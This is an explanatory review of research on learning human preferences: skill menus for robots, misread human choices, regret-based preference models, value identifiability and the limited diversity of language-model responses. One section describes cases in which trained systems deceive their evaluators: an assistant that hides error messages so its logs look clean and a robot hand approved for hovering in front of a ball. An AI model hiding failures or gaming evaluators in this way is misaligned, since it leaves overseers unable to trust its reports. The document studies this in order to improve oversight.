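The 120 labels separate competent movement from flailing. Almost everyone would agree on that distinction, so these labels are unlikely to favor one person's values over another's. The choice of recordings matters more, because if no expert wiped the counter, labeling the recordings cannot add that skill.

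### Whose values the experiments tested

In the main experiments on all seven systems, the answers or rewards came from a program that used a reward function or rule written by the researchers. They could therefore check what a system learned against that function or rule, which they could not do with a real person's values.

Some of the researchers also tried human feedback. Mu and colleagues answered queries themselves. The HaSD researchers did too, giving 1,400 answers in about an hour. The SRSD researchers supplied 400 labels in about 20 minutes. For one COLLIE task, Luan and colleagues had human labelers rate 40 clips in each of five runs. The average score was 361, compared with 362 when the program rated them.

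The people in these trials were applying a stated goal. COLLIE's labelers followed a task description, and S-EPOA's were told to prefer the clip in which the cheetah moved faster. The trials show that people can apply a given goal accurately enough for a system to learn from their answers, but the systems did not have to discover what the labelers themselves wanted. Even with a stated goal, the SRSD researchers' labels differed from the program's 30% of the time, partly over borderline cases such as paths that passed close to a target sector without entering it.

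It also matters whether a test used the same values that had shaped the menu.

| System | What shaped the menu | What the test rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| S-EPOA | No stated values | Seven preset tasks, after further training |
| OpTI-BFM | No stated values | Twelve tasks absent from pre-training |
| Controlled Diversity with Preference | A preferred place or direction | The same place or direction |
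| HaSD | Going far and avoiding hazards | Reaching new goals and avoiding the same hazards |
| COLLIE | Labels for bad places or movements | Moving fast or reaching new goals, with penalties for the same places or movements |
| SRSD | Labels naming the test tasks | The same tasks |
| SkiP | Expert recordings and labels for competence | Six kitchen tasks, after further training |

A high score on a preset task shows that the menu works for that task. When the same goal shaped the menu, as with SRSD, the score is no evidence of how well the menu would work for someone with a different goal. Of the seven systems, only OpTI-BFM was tested with frozen behaviors on values that had not influenced how those behaviors were learned.

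HaSD tested new goals but placed all of them outside the hazardous areas, so the test never rewarded anything that the first preferences had ruled out. COLLIE's cheetah test also kept to the original preferences, penalizing flipping over, which the labels had already discouraged. In that test, a controller using COLLIE's skills averaged 45 points for reaching random goals, compared with 33 for the best rival.

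None of these experiments tested for invisible differences. Researchers could do so with two reward functions that produce the same answers on a menu but disagree about some behavior outside it, as Ada's and Ben's do. They would then check whether the system could tell which one produced the answers, or at least detect that it could not. OpTI-BFM's 12 tasks do not test this, because the system received numerical rewards and the researchers judged it only on the behavior it selected.

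One of the HaSD experiments shows how such differences could arise. When the program preferred routes to the north-east, the system learned skills only for that area. Suppose a second person cares about a supply cupboard in the south-west, where no skill goes. She might always pick the route that goes least far north-east, which would suggest that she doesn't want to go that way, but we couldn't infer from her choices that she wants to visit the cupboard.

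### When to ask

The case for early feedback is strongest when most of what an agent learns by itself is useless. In the SRSD experiments, only 15% of the clips chosen at random for labeling from a four-legged robot, and 2% of those from a one-legged hopper, showed a relevant behavior. People choosing from a menu like that would spend most of their time comparing behaviors nobody wants, and might struggle to find the few good ones. Early feedback also steers the agent away from hazards while it is still exploring, before it does damage that a preference query after training can't undo.

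Even so, these systems begin with some unguided exploration. In the room with hazards, HaSD trained for the first 30,000 of its million steps before anyone answered a query, because comparisons of aimless movement provide little information. A physical robot could do damage in that time, so it would need other safeguards.

The case for late feedback is that people want different things. If the first respondents send the robot north, later ones can choose only among northern routes, and their answers won't reveal which routes are missing. A menu learned without anyone's preferences has gaps too, such as the front route that skill discovery omitted, but they don't come from one group's wishes. Developers can also reuse such a menu for new people without retraining the agent.

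A version of HaSD offers a compromise. It trains skills for several values of α, which controls how closely the skills follow the first respondents' preferences, and lets each user choose a value later without giving more feedback. At zero, the skills resemble those of the unguided method, so a user who disagrees with the first respondents can ignore their preferences but cannot substitute her own. The setting worked only within the range used in training. The researchers warn against negative values, which can produce skills that people would find harmful.

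Developers could also limit early feedback to behaviors that almost everyone rejects, and leave choices such as direction to later queries. In one of COLLIE's tasks, discouraging a cheetah robot from flipping over raised the score from METRA's 187 to 216 and removed little that a later user would miss. Another task ruled out every direction except north, which removed three quarters of the ground. But the ground behind the holes disappeared from the menu even though the labels covered only the holes, so developers would need to compare the guided skills with an unguided set before freezing the menu, and look for harmless behaviors that had disappeared.

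## Simulations and user studies in which the learner misreads a choice

Researchers can program a simulated user to answer queries exactly as the learner assumes, but people may answer differently. The learner can record a person's choice correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because it makes wrong assumptions about which options the person considered, what they were judging, or how much of each behavior they saw.

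### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts, but she never notices it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

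The same thing could happen with Ada and Ben's delivery robot. Suppose one of them picks the fast round from the original three, but the learner wrongly believes the polite round was also on offer. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, Ada would pick the fast round from all four 64% of the time, and Ben less than 2% of the time. The learner therefore takes this single choice as evidence favoring Ada's values over Ben's by a factor of about 36. But the choice is no evidence either way, since both pick the fast round from the real menu 84% of the time.

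Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, each with a goal in one corner and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from her real menu. The robot inferred her values from that route while assuming she had a different menu, then planned its own route. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real menu, so it is negative when the mistake helped. They ran 24 cases for each of five classes of mistake.

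| Class | Best option is on | How the assumed menu differs from the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both menus | Lacks some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both menus | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both menus | Lacks some and has extras | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only the assumed menu | Has extra options | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only the assumed menu | Lacks some and has extras | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the mistake usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's route. The high average in class B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

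In one B3 example, the person had only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and she took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed menu contained her route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she had rejected. Her choice was the worst item on the assumed menu, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava. This reversal can't happen in the other classes, because in A3 she has chosen the best option of all, and in B2 the assumed menu still contains whatever she rejected.

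The averages for A1 and A2 cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Each case in which the real menu is X and the assumed menu is Y can be paired with one in which the menus are swapped. If the person would choose the same route from both menus, the robot gains in the second case whatever it lost in the first, so the average regret is zero when the two cases are equally likely. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because people overlook options more often than they consider options that the designers forgot. A learner that assumes people saw every option will make mistakes of types A2 and B2.

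The researchers suggest assuming a large menu when in doubt, since this makes B3 less likely. This is reasonable, but it would not have helped with the peanuts or in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it took her walk through the lava as a rejection of that route. The robot's regret was 0.666.

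These experiments used demonstrations, where the learner has to infer what else the person could have done. A pairwise query removes most of that uncertainty because the options are the two clips shown. The learner could again misread choices if people pick from a long list, or if they adjust a task vector until the robot's behavior looks right and the learner assumes they considered every setting.

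### Mistakes about what the person is judging

Even when the learner has data on both options, it needs a model of how people choose between clips. The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the clip whose rewards add up to the higher total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends before it hits. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad happens in it, but most people would prefer the second.

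They proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. (This is a different use of the word from the one in the lava grids.) If actions have predictable results, then

regret = value of the start − (rewards in the clip + value of the end)

where the value of a situation is the most reward that anyone could collect from there on. The car heading for the wall ends in a situation of very low value, so its regret is high.

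The researchers also proved that summed reward can fail to identify the best behavior in three cases, even with unlimited answers about every pair of equal-length clips.

In the first case, people make no errors, so their answers show only how they rank the outcomes. As with the robot's two errands, we can't tell from this ranking alone whether a gamble is worth taking.

Another case is a task that can end early. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons between them come out the same. But the robot now gains one point per step and does best by never arriving. A common fix, which Christiano and colleagues used, is to make every run of the task the same length.

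In the last case, each clip is a single step, so the clips give no information about how much a person discounts later rewards. Developers of language models usually treat a whole response as one step.

Regret avoids all three problems. The best decisions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show what to do in each situation. But on a fixed menu, the top-ranked clip is only the best one available and may be full of mistakes. The proof also guarantees only the right behavior in the environment where people gave their answers.

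A study with 50 online workers tested which theory fits people better, summed reward or regret. The workers learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination, avoiding sheep. They learned what everything in the game was worth in dollars, then gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short clips. Regret predicted these preferences better, with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, but neither theory came close to explaining them fully. Both theories led to nearly optimal driving when there were plenty of preferences to learn from, but regret did so more often with small samples.

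Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, objected that the regret model requires people to be right about how the world works. For example, a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid might think that leaving by the left edge brings it back on the right, next to the treasure. She would then prefer a clip in which the robot heads left, even though the left edge is actually a dead end. A learner that assumes she knows about the dead end will infer that she values being at the left edge for its own sake.

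Their alternative adds the person's own estimate of what will happen next, right or wrong:

score = rewards in the clip + her estimate of the rewards still to come

The learner fits what a person wants and what she thinks will help her get it at the same time. If someone watching chess keeps choosing clips in which the opponent loses a queen, the learner can infer that she cares about winning and thinks taking queens helps. Marklund and Van Roy proved that any pair of functions that fits all her preferences between clips contains a reward function that correctly ranks long-run outcomes. One condition is that she expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually.

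This result also depends on having varied clips. Suppose every clip in which a robot picks up a parcel ends with the robot still holding it. We can then learn only the total value she places on the pickup and what she expects to follow it from her answers. To separate the two, we need a clip in which the robot picks up a parcel and then drops it.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

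Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people fit the theory. They used the same van game and again told everyone what each outcome was worth. Some people saw the summed reward or the regret of each clip on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of the two. For a third group, the only change was the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

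| What the researchers changed | Theory they aimed for | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figure for each clip | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
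| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Showing the figures is also impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the second game because the calculation wore people out.

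Rewording the question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this wording would make people think about where the van was likely to end up. The answers moved slightly in that direction, but only the shift toward regret was statistically clear.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments could not test this claim because they gave participants the values to use. There is still a good case for making the question clearer. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the route so far, where it leads, or how well the van is driving. If people interpret it differently, their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to their values.

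But a clearer question may be about something other than what the person wants the robot to do. Ben might say that the fast round shows better decision-making because it delivers parcels efficiently, and still want the robot to stop shoving people. The learner would then have an accurate record of his views on efficiency. Answers that fit the theory more closely can also produce a worse reward function. This happened when people learned to calculate summed reward, and the researchers attribute it to the identification problems above.

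A developer could check this by asking the same people both versions of the question and comparing the weights inferred from each. Differences might even be useful because, as the researchers point out, one question can reveal that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a mistake. The developer could also test predictions of what people choose when shown a new behavior and asked the plain question.

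People may also answer with the learner in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know their answers will train a system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan showing that a learner does worse when it wrongly assumes people are teaching it than when it wrongly assumes they are simply answering.

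### Different behaviors that look the same

In the examples so far, people saw what happened in each clip. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this problem with two examples. In the first, an assistant has to install two programs and can suppress error messages. The person judging it sees only a log. If the log does not mention the second program, she can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she usually assumes the assistant skipped it, she will prefer the clean log to one with an error, and the assistant will learn to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message. A suspicious person takes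 silence as a sign that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce long logs, even though that person would rather not read them.

When each course of events always produces the same log, there are provably only two ways for standard training to fail. If the trained behavior looks best but is not, it must either make people overestimate it more than they would the best behavior, or sacrifice something of value to avoid being underestimated.

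If the learner knows exactly what the person believes when she sees each log, it can use her Boltzmann answers to infer the average value, under her beliefs, of everything that could have produced that log. Suppose she sees a log of a successful installation and thinks it equally likely that error messages were left on or switched off. She values the installation at 8 if they were left on and 2 if they were switched off, so her answers reflect an average of 5. Values of 0 for leaving them on and 10 for switching them off would give the same average, but an assistant trained on those values would switch off the messages every time.

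Lang and colleagues showed that the ambiguity consists of exactly those changes in value that average to zero under the person's beliefs for every possible log and could result from adding up rewards step by step. The second requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity entirely, as in the example with long logs. In four small simulations, standard training never produced the best behavior. A learner that knew the person's beliefs did so in three, although the theory implies that one of these successes was luck.

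The main difficulty is finding out what people believe. Small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there was no ambiguity to begin with. But nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of events inside a computer. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), therefore describes beliefs as feature totals. A person judges a behavior by the totals she thinks it has, which may differ from the real ones.

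We can apply this to Ben. Suppose that he watches the slow, medium and fast rounds through a camera that never shows pedestrians, and assumes that the robot forces nobody aside. The rounds now seem to be worth 7, 10 and 14 points to him, when they are really worth 5, 6 and 8. With enough Boltzmann answers, a learner that uses the real totals will find

2a + 2b + c = 3 and 2a + c = 4

where a, b and c are again the weights on deliveries, noise and pedestrians. Ben's true weights, (2, −0.5, −2), do not satisfy the second equation. If the learner already knew that he values a delivery at two points, it would conclude that he doesn't care about pedestrians at all.

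A learner that correctly models Ben's beliefs would use his totals, which don't include pedestrians. It correctly infers that a is 2 and b is −0.5, and finds that c could be anything. This is far safer, because the learner can detect that c is still unknown. It could then show Ben the same three rounds with the pedestrians visible. Those answers give 2a + c = 2, so c must be −2. The two views of the same behaviors together identify all three weights, although full footage alone could not separate a from c on this menu.

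Lang and Forré proved a general version of this. The ambiguity disappears if the totals people believe in, across everything they might be shown, span all the combinations of features that can really occur. In place of the person's own list of features, the learner can use a longer one if a linear formula can convert it into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest looking for such a list in the internal representations of large pretrained models, but have not tested this.

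### Can behavior separate values from mistakes?

Each of these repairs requires the learner to know something about the person besides her choices, such as what she noticed or what she believed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argued that this is unavoidable. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. We observe only the result, her behavior π:

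p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behavior, so even knowing everything a person does would not rule out any account of what she wants. Watching her in more environments may not help, although it does reveal many of the differences that cancellation hides. Choosing for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend, does not help either, because whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behavior would be at least half the greatest possible loss.

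When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found several absurd explanations that are about as short as any. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts as she does. In another, her only desire is to do exactly what she does at every moment. They also showed that we can reverse both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and always plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The program for the reversed explanation is only slightly longer or shorter than the original.

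The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. The absurd explanations have to include a full description of her behavior, and the shortest such description might be her real values combined with her real way of thinking. In that case, the true explanation would be the simplest. The argument might also prove too much. We could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that just lists every event, yet few people conclude that physicists can't use simplicity to find the laws of nature.

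Even if this objection succeeds, the reversed explanation is still almost as simple as the true one. The comparison with physics also has limits, because we need to separate a person's values from her errors to give her what she wants, but not to predict what she will do. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them rather than to predict them.

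In practice, everyone assumes that people usually try to get what they want, which immediately rules out the reversed explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong accept such assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Less extreme cases are harder. If Ben keeps choosing the fast round after the polite one becomes available, he may care less about pedestrians than we thought, or he may not have been paying attention. His choices fit both explanations, but we would want the robot to act differently in each case.

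Later work has mostly studied how good the assumptions need to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward improved consistently as the model got closer to how people behaved. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, considered someone still learning to act well. They assumed that her mistakes diminish in a specified way over time, and proved that some methods can then infer her preferences, while in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

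Economists face the same problem when they try to infer values, beliefs and patience together from behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is impossible without further restrictions, but that fixing one part can help reveal another. For example, if we know that a player serving in a game only wants to win, we can learn about her beliefs from her choices. Similarly, developers with a menu of behaviors could first pay people to pick the clip that scores higher under a published rule, which would show how often they overlook a pedestrian or misjudge what comes next. Developers could then correct for those errors when asking what people prefer, as long as people make the same mistakes when judging clips by their own values as when applying someone else's rule.

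## Language-model studies: preferences the offered responses cannot show

Even people who judge every option carefully by their own values can choose only from the options they get. In language-model studies, an already trained model generates those options, usually two to four responses to one prompt. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a chatbot version in which the model generates two responses and the user clicks the better one. Large companies also employ full-time annotators to make such comparisons.

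The model builds a response from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and at one it follows the model's probabilities. Developers usually get several candidates by repeating the process independently, sometimes with several models. If a model answers a question about grief in religious terms one time in fifty, only about 8% of its sets of four responses will include a religious answer.

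*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also uses grief as an example. One group of users wants comfort that affirms their faith, and another wants secular advice. If all the candidate responses are secular, both groups will pick the best secular one, and we can't learn from their choices that the first group wanted something else.

### What 15,000 people chose

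Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens with everyday requests, such as those for productivity tips or story ideas. They used two dimensions of values from the World Values Survey, an international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy, diversity and a say in public decisions.

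The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and picked one of four responses to each, all written by Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One response was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand from answers written to reflect different values, so that two took opposite positions and one was balanced. The two dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts, and gender roles or individualism for the rest.

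Secular-rational or self-expression choices scored 1, balanced choices 0.5, and traditional or survival choices 0. People's average scores varied widely within every country, with most near the middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models landed on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

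The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that side two of the four options. But doing so also removed the most common answer in the United States. With the default included, scores shifted toward self-expression, although many people remained on the survival side.

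Chance also accounts for some of the variation. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, an average American had only about three scored choices on each. Someone picking at random among the three selected responses would then score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. The models' averages covered all the prompts, so chance affected them much less. We could separate real differences in values from chance by checking whether people who choose a traditional answer to one prompt also tend to choose traditional answers to other prompts.

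Neither problem affects the simpler measurement of how often the models offered the missing answers at all. When the researchers sampled four responses at a temperature of one, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival answer 30%, averaged across models.

### Training on the available answers

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether training could still pick up these values from existing data. They used the prompts from PRISM, which they considered the most diverse open preference dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) by recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models, an older group than the 21 in the survey. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

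For their test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a GPT-4o judge that always preferred whichever answer was closer to one chosen value. They then tried to teach that value to two Llama models in four ways:

- prompt steering, which puts ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones
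- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge compares the model's new answers with those in the dataset

The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for DPO with the smaller Llama model:

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent samples | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse answers |
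|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Sampling from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, so PRISM's answers were not completely uniform. Across the three methods that retrain the model, PRISM's answers gave win rates of 50% to 65%. The deliberately diverse answers gave 55% to 96%, and did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model toward survival values with a prompt.

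The weak results fit the orthogonality test from reward theory. If all four answers are equally secular, they tie under the judge's scoring and the software picks a winner arbitrarily. Even GRPO, which generates new answers during training, gained little from the independent samples in most cases.

Unlike the robot experiments, this one tested whether the same menu could reveal opposite values. However, PRISM's format may have contributed to the uniformity, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to express a point of view.

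### Asking for answers that differ

The responses in the last column of the table came from what Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model wrote all four in one output, so the earlier answers could influence the later ones. Although the prompt did not mention any particular values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

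Independent sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. If every prompt were alike, a 15% chance of finding a traditional answer among four independent samples would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional. Reaching the 60% chance that one request for four diverse answers gave would then take about 23 samples. Real prompts would probably require more, because some almost never produce a traditional answer.

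Raising the temperature didn't consistently bring in more values either, across several settings up to one that the researchers compared. Temperature changes the choice of tokens, and thousands of different wordings can express the same attitude. When the researchers told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four independent samples began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When they asked for diverse values, the answers included a suggestion to spend five minutes on the task and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

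*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites related evidence that the cause lies in what the model has learned. It attributes to Liu the finding that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant the same thing. DPO had reduced the variety of answers, which supervised fine-tuning had preserved.

Other methods can also make the menu more varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model for several plausible responses and their likelihoods, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments instead of generated responses. It selects comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too similar.

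Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, people chose among one default response and three deliberately diverse ones, and in later rounds all four were diverse by design. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people chose among the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same menu. The annotators are not a representative sample, partly because all of them needed some English. Among those in India, 69% were men.

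### How far the finding extends

The researchers chose the two value dimensions, but had some evidence that these mattered. In an earlier study, about 200 people in each country could describe a better response if none of the options suited them, and the two dimensions stood out in their preferences. The dimensions did not explain differences between countries, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters.

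This choice weakens the case for the remedy more than the case against ordinary sampling. If training cannot pick up two of the best-known differences in human values, we have reason to doubt that it picks up subtler ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success on the same two dimensions doesn't show that asking for diverse answers would reveal every other difference. What counts as diverse depends on the model, so its answers may omit a value it rarely associates with the prompt. Also, 40% of the new sets still had no traditional answer.

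Errors by the GPT-4o judge are a smaller concern. On PRISM comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, it scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Its mistakes could shift the exact figures, but the same judge was used for labeling and testing on all three datasets, and the preferences it labeled became much easier to learn when only the candidate responses changed.

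Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reached a similar conclusion by following models through training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and measured how often each model took a supportive, opposing or neutral position. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. Preference training on standard datasets usually changed them much less, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values, though one method raised the average probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two responses took clearly different positions, preference training could change the model's values.

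In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of the preferences they found. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) likewise reports that a small set of preferences describes people's choices across many topics. This might mean human preferences are simpler than Zhang and colleagues suggest. But candidate responses that vary in only a few ways would produce the same pattern, so we would need more varied menus to tell which explanation is right.

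### Are models really so uniform?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models give similar answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, most of their answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

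Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some uniformity remained.

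They also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers were. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a group of people might use it just as often as models do. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that AI had written most of them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

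This criticism applies less to Zhang and colleagues, because they compared the models with what people chose. The reanalysis also supports their remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request reduced the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the total number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase.

People's choices may make later menus more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes evidence that annotators favor answers the model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward function that captured those choices perfectly would still make the next version's answers more conventional.

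### What changes when the menu is frozen

Llama could write answers reflecting traditional and survival values when asked, and it wrote the ones in the survey. The gap therefore came from how the researchers sampled the model's responses rather than from a limit on what it could produce. Developers could still get those answers from a frozen version of such a model by changing the request. Similarly, frozen robot models sometimes have good behaviors that the standard way of choosing a task vector fails to find.

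PRISM's stored answers are a fixed menu, so nobody can add a religious answer to a conversation from 2023. More annotators would help only with sets of answers that already differ in the values they express.

Developers who plan to freeze a set of responses therefore need to vary the responses first. They could test the set as Zhang and colleagues tested PRISM, by having simulated annotators with opposite values label the same responses. If the labels are mostly ties, or training on them produces nearly identical models, choices from that set can't distinguish those values. The test takes few resources, but developers can only run it for values they have thought of.

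### Comments and edits

Another option is to let people say that something is missing. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators looked at candidate replies for 400 situations and could reject them all. Both rejected every reply in 20 situations, and at least one did so in 46. Preference datasets often discourage such answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators mark both responses as invalid, but only for serious failures. If both just needed improvement, annotators had to choose one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when people are unsure but have to answer, their answer may not reflect a preference.

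In written comments, people can describe things they wanted that none of the offered responses contained, although someone then has to interpret the comments. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to describe an ideal conversation and what was missing from theirs, and the answers averaged 29 words. In Community Alignment, people explained 44% of their choices.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried a more structured version in *CoVal*. They had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four responses written from different points of view, then rate six criteria for a good answer, with the option to add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and a serious discussion of work incentives. Some criteria conflicted. One person wanted a response about polygyny in Senegal to avoid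 religious commentary, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context.

The researchers turned these criteria into scores and tested them on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's average ordering for about 75% of pairs. This is evidence that stated criteria carry over to responses people have not seen. But the new responses were all rewrites of the one people had ranked highest, and some were rewritten to meet the criteria, so the test did not go far beyond the original menu.

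People can supply a missing response by editing one they were offered. If someone changes a reply before using it, we learn that she prefers her version, which was not on the menu, to the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that writing and coding assistants already record many such changes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people marked passages they disliked, and the researchers trained a model on pairs of responses that differed by one improved passage. This worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses. The evaluation used only four human judges and 40 prompts, and it measured which answers people liked better overall, not whether the edits revealed differences in values.

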